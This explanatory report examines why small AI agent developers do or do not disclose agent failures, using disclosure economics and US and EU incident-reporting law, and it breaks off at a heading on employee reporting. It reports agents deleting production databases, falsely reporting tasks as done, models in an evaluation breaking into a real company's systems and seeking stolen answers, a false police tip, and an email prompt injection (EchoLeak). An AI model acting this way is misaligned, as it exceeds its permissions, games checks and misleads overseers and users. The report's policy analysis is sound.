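# Why Small AI Developers Do or Do Not Disclose Unsafe Behaviour by Their Agents

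## Small developers, agent failures and the ways to report them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code terminal or an email account. Large companies build agents, as do startups, university groups and small non-profits. Sometimes an agent does something that neither its developer nor its user intended, such as deleting data, working around an instruction, or claiming to have finished work it never did. Outsiders often learn of such a failure only if the developer tells them. Whether a small developer does so depends partly on the law, what it expects to lose, and who is there to receive the report.

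The question became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models under evaluation had gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within days, Anthropic disclosed similar failures from its own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). That year's new rules were aimed at the same large laboratories. Matias and Zhang point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that New York's RAISE Act selects models by the money and computing power used to train them, without considering what an agent can do.

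### How a small developer makes an agent

Nearly every current agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot access files or databases on its own, so the developer adds ordinary code, called scaffolding, which sends it the user's request, standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of available tools. The model's output names a tool and what to do with it, for instance a command to run in a terminal. The scaffolding runs the command and feeds the result back to the model, and the loop repeats until the task is complete or some limit stops it. How much damage a wrong step can do depends largely on the agent's permissions. For example, an agent is much safer with a key that only lets it read a database than with one that lets it delete the database.

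There is no settled line between an agent and a chatbot with a few added features. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents. To count as an agent, a system had to run with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal, change its surroundings through tools and cope with loosely specified tasks. In practice, this meant at least three tool calls without help from the user, and write access to a computer. Coding agents easily meet both requirements.

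Few developers of agents train the model their agents run on. Most pay a model provider for access over the internet. Others download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters its maker has released, and run it on their own machines. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence, from interviews with 20 teams at organisations ranging from startups to global firms. Seventeen teams used closed models, 14 used off-the-shelf models with no further training, and 17 wrote their own scaffolding. The researchers found some of the teams through their own contacts and included both large and small organisations, so these proportions are not specific to small developers. Still, small firms are unlikely to train their own models more often than multinationals do. Staufer and colleagues also found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied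 run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, though their selection leans towards famous products and billion-dollar companies.

A small developer is a startup, university group or small non-profit that builds or trains agents and falls below the size or computing thresholds in frontier AI laws. A shop with three employees that buys an agent and uses it is a deployer because it did not build the agent, while a firm that builds an agent for its own staff is both a developer and a deployer. Some teams told Pan and colleagues that they release agents internally first because errors there have milder consequences; fewer people also see those errors.

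Startups and research groups have different things at stake. A startup's income depends on the trust of its buyers, who are giving an unfamiliar product access to their systems. A research group usually has no such customers. Its standing depends on publications, and an agent that misbehaves in an interesting way can lead to one. In June 2026, for example, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads, which Matias and Zhang rate as more worrying than the laboratories' accidents. That was a planned demonstration, though, and a group gets no such reward for reporting an embarrassing accident in its own experiment that teaches nothing new. Small non-profits can be in either position, depending on whether they rely on a product or on research.

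### A deleted database

In a hypothetical case, a startup with 12 employees sells a coding agent that runs on a rented model. An engineer at one of its customers asks the agent to repair a failing test. The agent finds a key in the project's files that gives it full rights over the customer's databases. It treats the production database, which the customer's business runs on, as a leftover test copy and deletes it. The database held the names, addresses and orders of the customer's clients, which are personal data.

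A similar failure occurred in April 2026. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the founder of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, reported that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database with a single command. The command also deleted the backups held by Railway, its cloud provider, and the outage lasted 30 hours. The case shows how such a failure unfolds, but very little about what a small agent developer would have disclosed. Cursor was not a small developer, and the public account came from PocketOS, which had deployed the agent and suffered the loss.

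### Who holds the evidence

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists three kinds of material an investigator needs to find out why an agent failed: logs of all the agent's inputs and outputs, documentation of how the system works and what recently changed in it, and information about the tools the agent used. In the invented case, no single party has all three.

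| Party | In the invented case | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent builder | The 12-person startup | System prompt, scaffolding code, history of changes, logs of each run if it keeps them | Details of the model's training; most of what else is on the customer's systems |
| Model provider | The company that rents out the model | Exact model version, training details, recent prompts and outputs | The customer's own records; the extent of the loss |
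| Deployer | The customer | The engineer's request, the keys and permissions, the database's own logs, knowledge of what is missing | The scaffolding code; often the system prompt and the model's intermediate reasoning |

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that one step is rarely enough to explain an agent's failure, which makes the split matter more. With an older kind of AI system, an investigator could often look at one input and one output. An agent's failure builds up over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and reads from memory, in a combination that may never have arisen during testing. In the invented case, the delete command might look sensible by itself because the agent made its mistake many steps earlier, when it misread a configuration file. Their paper is about agents under attack, but the point also applies to agents that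 fail without being attacked.

The startup is usually the best placed of the three, since its scaffolding sits between the model and the tools and can record the traffic in both directions. If it kept no logs, the fallback is the provider's copy, which doesn't exist for a downloaded model and is otherwise kept only for a limited time. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses from its developer interface for up to 30 days, and it lets approved customers keep their content out of those logs. Anthropic made 30-day retention a condition for business use of its most capable models in August 2026, while OpenAI was testing a way to detect misuse without retaining customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Both retention policies are meant to catch misuse, and a startup that begins its inquiry in the sixth week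 may find nothing left under either. Where the logging rules of the EU's AI Act apply, logs must be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that the rules prescribe no specific fields for tool calls or memory, and that even six months can be too short for a slow compromise.

Staufer and colleagues describe the agents that businesses build on HubSpot's platform as a joint product in which neither HubSpot nor the business can fully see what the other contributed. So even a small developer that is willing to disclose a failure may be able to report only what happened, and have to guess at why.

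### Incident, near miss and flaw

An agent failure is an action by an agent that its developer or user did not intend and that caused or could have caused harm. It is an incident if it caused harm, as with the deleted database. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that runs a public monitor of AI incidents, makes the same distinction. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated rationale, classes the PocketOS case as an incident because reservations and customer records were actually lost.

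Suppose instead that the startup's agent issues the same delete command, but the key it found gives read-only access, so the command fails and the data survives. This is a near miss. Safety researchers value near misses because the agent behaves the same way in both cases, so they can learn the same lesson without any data being lost. Near misses are also the easiest events to keep quiet, because the customer may not notice that anything happened.

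A flaw is a reproducible weakness in a system, whether or not it has led to a failure. Outside researchers found a well-known example, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the agent hand over confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues observe that the public notices still leave out what an investigator would need to determine why the agent complied.

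Other writers define these terms differently, which matters when comparing counts. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" for both harmful events and near misses. The OECD uses a separate term, "hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, use "flaw" as the broadest term, covering problems whether or not they have caused harm. A startup that had one deletion, four failed attempts at deletion and one underlying weakness could truthfully report one incident or five, depending on whether it counted the near misses.

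### Four audiences

Disclosure means telling anyone outside the organisation about a failure, whether the affected party, a regulator, a confidential exchange or the public. A developer can tell one of these and not the others. A startup that lists no failures on its website may still have told every customer it harmed, so its public silence is weak evidence that it hid anything from them.

The affected party needs the information most urgently. In the hypothetical case, the customer discovers within minutes that its database is gone. It needs the startup to tell it which key the agent used, whether the agent touched other systems, and whether any data leaked before the deletion. It can then cancel the key, restore what it can, and warn its own clients, who are also affected but have no contract with the startup. After a near miss, or when an agent has falsely reported a task as done, the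 customer may not learn there was a problem unless the startup tells it.

Unlike a customer, a regulator can compel answers, order a repair, impose a fine, or notice that several firms have reported the same fault. But its power to punish makes people careful about what they volunteer. Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries in the United States and concluded that a single system seldom serves both learning and accountability, because the two goals require opposite designs.

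That tension is the reason for confidential exchanges, which keep reports secret but pass on the lessons. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) sets out a draft for one, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. It would collect reports of security incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations and turn recurring failures into guidance. More than 120 organisations belong to the coalition behind it, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), and participants would have to keep detailed records of what went wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already runs an exchange among its members, but these are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that near misses generally belong in voluntary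 channels, since a legal duty with a low threshold would bury serious reports under trivial ones. The Forum has an interest in that conclusion because its members would bear such a duty, though the worry about volume is reasonable.

A startup can also report privately to its model provider, which is the party that can fix a weakness in the model itself. But Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting channels and found that recipients do not pass reports on to others by default. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* points out that a flaw in one model can recur across dozens of products that run on it. The builders of those products therefore have good reason to want to hear about it.

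Publishing an agent failure lets other startups on the same model check their own agents, buyers compare suppliers, and researchers look for patterns. It also informs competitors, lawyers and anyone who wants to exploit the weakness before it is fixed, and the developer cannot take the news back. Public incident databases depend heavily on publication. Ezell and colleagues note that the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database, a volunteer-run collection, source incidents from news articles. A failure that a startup settles privately with its customer will probably never appear in either, and failures that do appear will usually come without the logs that could explain them.

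## What economic theory predicts about disclosure

Economists showed in the early 1980s that under some conditions almost every seller will reveal what it knows, including bad news, even if no law requires it. Small developers of agents meet few of those conditions, and each one they don't meet gives them a different reason to stay silent about an incident such as an agent deleting a customer's database. The models come from work on product sales, accounting and law enforcement. None of them concerns AI, so applying them to agents relies on reasoning rather than evidence.

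### Silence read as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the argument with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may leave the box unlabelled or write "at least six", but may not lie. A buyer who reads "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers should assume that an unlabelled box is empty. Since buyers think this way, the seller does best to write the true number. Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again, and who therefore has the most to gain from misleading people.

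The same logic applies to developers. Suppose each has a safety quality between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), spread evenly, so that the average is 0.5. Each developer knows its own quality, and buyers pay in proportion to the quality they expect. If every developer stayed silent, buyers would pay 0.5 for any agent. A developer at 0.8 would lose 0.3 by staying silent, so it publishes its safety record, as does every other developer above 0.5. Those still silent now average 0.25, which gives developers between 0.25 and 0.5 a reason to publish too. The average falls again, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by disclosing. Unravelling leads developers to publish their failures along with their successes. For example, a startup with one deletion in 50,000 runs will disclose it if buyers would otherwise assume ten.

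Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman and a buyer, and stated the conditions it requires. Communication must be free, and the buyer must be able to detect any withholding, which in effect means checking the statement "I have reported everything I know." The second condition is hard for someone buying an agent to meet. Unlike a buyer who can open a box and count the apples, a customer who reads that an agent once deleted a database cannot tell how many other deletions the developer left out.

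Buyers also have limited time. In Milgrom's model of a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, the seller reports the most favourable ones. A startup with 40 test results and a sales page with room for five will show its best five. A sensible buyer assumes the other 35 are no better than the worst of those five, so the startup does not fool buyers on average. But the buyer cannot tell a startup whose other results were nearly as good from one whose other results were terrible.

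Where quality is too hard to verify, Grossman suggested that a warranty can signal it in place of disclosure, as long as breakdowns are easy to observe. A startup cannot prove that its agent is safe, but it can promise to pay for any database the agent deletes. If it offers only partial cover, buyers will suspect that it knows the agent is unsafe. The promise is worth only as much as the startup can pay.

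### The cost of a report

Unravelling stops early if disclosure has a cost. Verrecchia added such a cost to the model in 1983, and Smith explains the result in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. The cost can be the work of producing and verifying the information, or the advantage the information gives competitors. For the startup with the deleted database, it includes the days an engineer spends reconstructing the run from logs, a lawyer's review of the draft, and the use a competitor's sales staff will make of the disclosure.

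Call the cost c and measure it on the same scale as quality. A developer of quality x earns x − c if it publishes. If it stays silent, it earns whatever buyers pay for a silent developer's agent, which is the average quality of all the silent developers. Suppose that everyone below some threshold t is silent. Their average is then t/2, and a developer exactly at the threshold earns the same either way:

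t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

With c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2. Buyers pay 0.1 for a silent developer's agent, and the developer at 0.2 would also earn 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 by publishing, so it is indifferent between the two. The worst fifth of developers stay silent and the rest publish. If the cost doubles to 0.2, the silent share doubles to two fifths, and once the cost reaches 0.5, nobody publishes. Some silent developers are better than buyers think. A developer at 0.15 stays silent and receives 0.1, because publishing would raise its price by only 0.05 and cost 0.1.

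Smith also points out that a firm would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. Publishing shifts money from worse developers to better ones but does not raise the average price. In the example, developers earn 0.5 on average if nobody publishes, and only 0.42 if four fifths of them pay 0.1 each to do so. Developers who do not yet know how safe their agents will be therefore share an interest in a norm of not disclosing. Society may not share that interest, since information that takes away a developer's advantage can be useful to everyone else.

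Better measurement makes disclosure more likely. According to Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, Verrecchia later showed that the threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information does a firm more damage. If developers had an accepted way of measuring how often agents fail, withholding the figure would look worse than withholding a vague impression does now.

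### Doubt about what the developer knows

Buyers of an AI agent often don't know whether the startup has counted the agent's failures, whereas buyers in Grossman's model know that the seller has counted the apples. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed one answer in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. Investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, so some managers with bad news can withhold it without being found out.

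Let p be the chance that a developer knows its own quality (Smith's notes use the letter for the opposite chance). Publishing is free again, and every developer that knows its quality to be above t publishes. Two groups are silent. A share 1 − p of all developers do not know their quality, and these average 0.5. A further share p × t know that they are below the threshold, and these average t/2. Buyers pay the average over both groups, and at the threshold that price must equal t:

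t = [(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

The solution is t = s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − p. The share of all developers who are silent also equals s.

| Chance that a developer knows its quality (p) | Threshold below which it hides what it knows (t) | Share of all developers who are silent (s) | Share of the silent who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 68% |
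| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 11% |

The first row could describe a market in which most developers log every run of their agents and read the logs. About two thirds of the silent developers are hiding something, so buyers pay only 0.24 for their agents. In the last row, hardly any developers keep usable logs. Only about one silent developer in ten is hiding something, so buyers still pay 0.47, nearly as much as for an average agent. A developer that knows its agent is worth 0.3 would publish in the first market but stay silent in the last.

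Poor logging makes silence easier to excuse, even for a startup with excellent logs, provided that buyers cannot see them. The startup is protected because buyers generally believe that firms like it do not know what their agents do. Every developer that shows its customers a working log weakens this belief and makes silence a little harder for the others to excuse.

The two explanations fit different failures. Smith suggests that disclosure costs are the more likely reason for silence when managers clearly have the information. For example, a startup can hardly claim not to know about a deletion after the customer has complained about it. Doubt about what the developer knows matters more for near misses and for tasks that an agent falsely reported as done, because the startup may not have noticed them.

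Jung and Kwon also describe how managers who had been withholding information may disclose it when investors learn bad news from another source, to show that things are less bad than investors fear. Suppose a competitor's agent destroys a customer's records and the story reaches the press. Buyers now think worse of every silent developer, so a startup whose agent has tried to delete records four times and failed each time may publish those attempts. If the attempts are months old, the disclosure also reveals that the startup had been withholding them.

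### Not looking

A law that obliges developers to disclose what they know may give them a reason to find out less. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) modelled firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products will cause. In their model, a firm that is free to stay silent publishes good results and withholds bad ones. If it must publish both, the knowledge is worth less to it, so fewer firms pay to learn about the harm.

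The 0-to-1 example shows the size of the effect. When p = 0.2, a silent developer earns 0.47. If a developer tests its agent and may keep the result to itself, it still earns 0.47 after a poor result and earns more after a good one. Its average gain from testing is (1 − t)²/2, or about 0.14, so it will run any test that costs less than that. Under the duty, buyers know that a silent developer has not tested, and they pay it the plain average, 0.5. A developer that does test also earns 0.5 on average, since good and bad results cancel out, so it gains nothing from testing. Part of the reason is that buyers no longer suspect silent developers of hiding poor results. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, a firm keeps some reason to test, because it can adjust its price to what it learns, but that reason is always weaker under the duty.

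A duty to disclose gives buyers everything that firms know, but more firms test when they are free to stay silent, so more good news comes out. Polinsky and Shavell found that either rule can be better for society, depending on the case, and could not find a simple way to tell which one will be.

The result also depends on who pays for the harm. It holds if firms are not liable, and also under negligence, where a firm pays only if it took less care than the law demands. Firms then take the required care, and customers bear the remaining losses. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm however careful it was. Customers who are sure of full compensation therefore do not need to know the risk, and the disclosure rule makes no difference.

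However, when customers can reduce the harm by taking precautions, a strictly liable firm gains from telling them even bad news, provided that the law also holds careless customers responsible. For example, a startup that had to pay for every database its agent deleted would want customers to know about the failure so that they would give the agent read-only access.

Other economists have reached different conclusions about whether disclosure should be mandatory. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that sellers should have a duty to disclose, because sellers who are allowed to stay silent spend too much on gathering information. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that such a duty leads to the best outcome if sellers start out knowing no more than buyers, but not if they already know more before they investigate. Startup founders usually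 have some idea of how reliable their agent is before they test it, so they are closer to the second situation.

The disincentive may also be weaker for agents than the model suggests. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms choose how much care to take before they learn the risk, so what they learn never makes the product safer. An engineer at a startup reads logs mainly to find and fix faults, and would still have that reason to read them under a duty to disclose. The duty is more likely to discourage work that measures failures without helping anyone fix them, such as paying an outside evaluator to estimate how often the agent exceeds its instructions.

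Legislators can also require the testing itself. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a disclosure duty would be desirable if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but their examples show that real rules omit important tests. American regulations require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and do not require them to test the durability of the cables. Mattress makers must test how their products withstand a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A regulator listing the right tests for every kind of AI agent would miss many more.

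A duty to keep logs is easier to write than one that requires someone to foresee the failure. A startup can comply without ever reading its logs, but a customer, court or investigator can still use them later to establish what happened. This makes it riskier for the startup to keep quiet.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning directly to AI in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. They argue that reporting has to be in the interest of those who report. Like the Frontier Model Forum, they would leave less serious events to voluntary reporting, and they say that broad or ambiguous duties can discourage participation. They base this proposal on practice in other industries and do not test it on AI developers of any size.

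### The penalty for reporting and the penalty for getting caught

A regulator can make reporting attractive by punishing those who report less than those who hide. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much less. In their model, someone who has caused harm can report it and pay a penalty r, or say nothing and pay a larger penalty s if an investigation uncovers it. Writing q for the chance of being found out, the person reports if

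r ≤ q × s

Kaplow and Shavell recommend setting r, the penalty for people who report themselves, equal to q × s, the expected penalty for those who don't. People then take as much care as before, because the expected penalty for causing harm is unchanged, and the authority saves the expense of investigating those who come forward. A lower r would make more people willing to cause the harm. The argument therefore supports a large discount for reporting, but not complete forgiveness.

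Suppose the startup in the running example faces a penalty of $500,000 if a regulator discovers that it concealed the deletion. If the chance of discovery is 10%, concealment costs it $50,000 on average, and it will report if the penalty for reporting is no higher than that. The real chance may be well above 10%, because the customer knows about the deletion and may complain. If the deletion was blocked and nobody outside the startup saw it, the chance might be only 1%. The startup would then accept a cost of no more than $5,000 to report it, and a week of an engineer's time could easily cost that much. Developers will therefore report near misses only if reporting costs them almost nothing.

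A startup fears losing business as well as legal penalties. Suppose it would lose a $60,000 contract if it published the failure or if someone exposed the concealment. With the original 10% chance of exposure, silence costs it 10% of $560,000, or $56,000 on average. Publishing costs $60,000 even if the regulator charges nothing. A safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish people who report in good faith, would therefore not be enough to persuade the startup to report. A confidential channel might, since the buyer would not hear of the report.

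The startup also has some control over q, the chance of discovery. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, an authority examines people at random, and those people cannot influence how often it does so. A developer, however, can lower q by recording less or deleting logs early, unless a law or a customer prevents it. Without a logging requirement, a heavy penalty for concealment could therefore lead developers to keep less evidence instead of reporting more.

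Raising the penalty can also backfire when the money goes to buyers. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must pay damages to buyers if they discover that it withheld information. The seller discloses less often when either the damages or the chance of discovery rises. This is probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a product they know little about, so withholding information lowers the sale price by less. Kaplow and Shavell's penalty goes to the state, so it has no such effect on the price. A startup that sells to businesses could face both kinds of penalty at once, and the models do not show which effect would be stronger.

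### Lessons that competitors get for free

In the arguments so far, the developer who reports gets the benefit, as a better price or a smaller penalty. But much of the benefit of a failure report goes to other developers whose agents run on the same model. There are likely to be many of them, because over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

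Imagine 30 startups whose coding agents run on the same model. One of them discovers that the agent mistakes production databases for test copies when the configuration file has a certain layout. Writing this up would cost that startup $10,000 and save the other 29 startups $2,000 each, or $58,000 in total. But it has already fixed its own agent, so it gains nothing by writing the report. If each of the 30 had one such lesson and all shared, each would spend $10,000 and save $58,000. But any startup could withhold its own lesson and still save $58,000, and if they all reason that way, nobody reports anything.

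Economists call such a benefit a public good, and taking it without contributing is free riding. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) analyses the problem in cybersecurity, where firms can improve their defences by sharing information but are tempted to free ride. The US government had already encouraged industries to set up centres for sharing it. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes a need to share information about unsuccessful attacks, which are close to near misses, as well as successful ones. Network Computing, a trade publication, reported that participants in information-sharing groups typically waited for others to go first because they did not want to expose their own weaknesses.

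A confidential exchange makes reporting somewhat less damaging to developers, but they can still free ride on what others report. The exchange could limit access to members who contribute, though a member can always claim to have had no failures, and this is hard to disprove when others are unsure what that member knows. Small developers would find it particularly hard to watch one another because there are hundreds of them, whereas six large companies can notice when one of them never contributes. Trout and colleagues regard parts of the infrastructure for insuring agents as public goods too. They want insurers to build a shared incident database, which would give the work to organisations that profit from having the information.

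Reporting a weakness may also harm a startup less if its competitors share it. Smith distinguishes news about a single firm from news about a whole market. If the startup can show that the fault lies in the rented model, buyers should think less of every agent built on that model, leaving the startup at less of a disadvantage to its competitors. But often only the model provider has the evidence needed to show this.

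### What size changes

In theory, small developers' fixed reporting costs and limited assets mostly discourage disclosure, while having few customers and little reputation can either encourage or discourage it. These effects are untested for developers of agents.

Fixed costs have the clearest effect on disclosure. Suppose a proper report costs $20,000 in staff and legal time, whatever the size of the firm. If a startup with the best safety reputation would sell $200,000 more than it would with the worst, its c is 0.1, and the least safe fifth of startups stay silent. For a large developer with $20 million at stake, the same report gives a c of 0.001, and only the least safe 0.2% would stay silent. Large firms also face costs that small ones avoid, such as layers of review and press attention. But unless those costs grow as fast as sales, a report still costs the small firm more relative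 to its sales, so a short standard form would help small firms most.

A startup with only a few customers can call each of them on the day of a failure. Those customers may also know the startup well enough to ask whether it keeps logs, which makes it harder for the startup to claim it didn't know about a failure. Both make private disclosure more likely. Public disclosure is riskier, because losing one contract can put the startup out of business, and it has less benefit once the customers already know. A startup could therefore tell its customers about failures that never appear in any incident database.

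A new firm has less reputation to lose, so bad news should do it less harm, but its buyers also have less evidence to weigh against that news. Laplace's rule, a common way to estimate a failure rate from few observations, adds one to the number of failures and two to the number of runs, then divides the first total by the second. If an agent makes one unsafe deletion after 49 clean runs, the estimate rises from about 2% to about 4%, while after 9,999 clean runs it rises from 0.01% to 0.02%. The estimate doubles in both cases, but only the first increase is large enough that it would frighten a buyer.

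A young company can also try to build a reputation for candour. Smith notes that managers of established companies disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, and suggests that they do so partly to seem forthcoming and partly because they fear lawsuits. Reputation motivates a firm only if it expects to last long enough to benefit, and many startups cannot count on that.

Limited assets weaken any threat of punishment. Kaplow and Shavell's largest possible penalty can be read as everything the offender owns. If a startup has $100,000, a fine of $500,000 is in practice a fine of $100,000, and with a 10% chance of discovery the startup will report only if reporting costs no more than $10,000. Strict liability also loses the advantage that Polinsky and Shavell found in it, because customers need to know the risk if the startup cannot pay for a lost database. The startup then has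 a reason to hide that risk, unless an insurer would pay. And if a report would bring a claim larger than everything the company owns, reporting would certainly bankrupt it, while staying silent would do so only if someone found out.

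## What the law requires of a small developer

The main AI laws in the United States and the European Union would not require the 12-person startup to tell anyone that its agent deleted a customer's database. The American laws apply to companies that train the largest models, and in most cases require a report only after a disaster. The EU's reporting duty covers firms of every size, but only for a list of sensitive uses that does not include coding, and it will not apply until December 2027. The startup's clearest duty comes from an older law on personal data, which requires it to tell its customer but not the public.

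### The computing threshold

Three American states have passed nearly identical laws on the most powerful AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, is already in force. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require frontier developers to report incidents, and define them as developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. That much computation would take nearly four months on 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second. Few startups or university groups could pay for such a run.

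A second threshold, annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, separates "large" frontier developers from the rest. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of certain risk assessments, and only they face fines for failing to report an incident. A young company that has raised enough money to train a frontier model but sells very little would therefore have to report incidents but face no penalty for failing to do so.

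The startup in the running example rents its model and has trained nothing, so it falls outside all three acts. It is less obvious whether the acts cover a startup that fine-tunes a model, or trains an existing model further on new examples. All three acts add the computing used for fine-tuning to that used for the original training run. If a startup downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses another 10^22 to fine-tune it, the result is a frontier model.

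Fine-tuning a large open-weight model probably doesn't make the startup a frontier developer. In California and New York, the definition depends on the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the startup's own 10^22 operations are one ten-thousandth of the threshold. Illinois left those words out. Its act covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications count the computing used in the original training run. A court would probably still look at the startup's own computing, because otherwise a student who fine-tuned a large open-weight model for an afternoon would become a frontier developer, but the text is ambiguous.

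New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. The California and Illinois acts have no such exemption, though hardly any research groups come near the threshold.

The three states differ mainly in their deadlines and in who receives the report.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
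| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| First anonymised summary for lawmakers | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
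| Maximum fine (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |

The reports can be very short. A developer gives the date, the reason the event qualifies and a brief description. The reporting forms must also cover whether the event involved internal use of the model. All three acts exempt the reports from public records laws, so another startup using the same model would learn at most what appears in the anonymised annual summary.

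Each deadline starts when the developer learns of the incident, which may be long after it happened. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an example from a large laboratory, in which a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Even if the event had been serious enough to report under these acts, a 72-hour deadline would not have started until September. A developer that seldom reads its logs could go months without reporting an incident and still comply with the law, which adds to the reasons economists have identified for not looking.

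### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three acts share one definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The acts define such a risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.
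- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The database deletion falls well short of this definition. The acts count intangible property, which could include data, but the loss would have to exceed $1 billion. If the agent had lied about the deletion, that would not qualify either, because the last category covers only deception of the frontier developer, not of the startup or its customer.

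The July 2026 breach, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, was much more serious but may not have met the definition either. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), only the category for deception could apply, since nobody was hurt and the financial loss was limited, and each part of that category was open to argument.

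The models got around restrictions and tried to pass the evaluation with stolen answers. But they may just have been using every means available to solve the task, and the public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The condition about testing was easier to meet, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill in a sealed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in AI make its actions more consequential, and that this breach caused nothing close to mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. They conclude that OpenAI was arguably not obliged to report it.

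Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that the law gets the order wrong. The acts require a developer to decide whether a model deceived it, or showed a new level of danger, before any duty to report arises, but often only an investigation can establish this. Arnold and Llerena would have developers report unexpected behaviour, safety failures and signs of dangerous capability even when no harm has followed.

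Four months later, on 30 November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that no escape by an AI agent had yet clearly met the definition. They were discussing agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that had entered other organisations' systems. A small developer's agent is likely to do less damage than theirs, so the definition would exclude nearly all of its failures even if the computing threshold did not.

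### Employees who want to report

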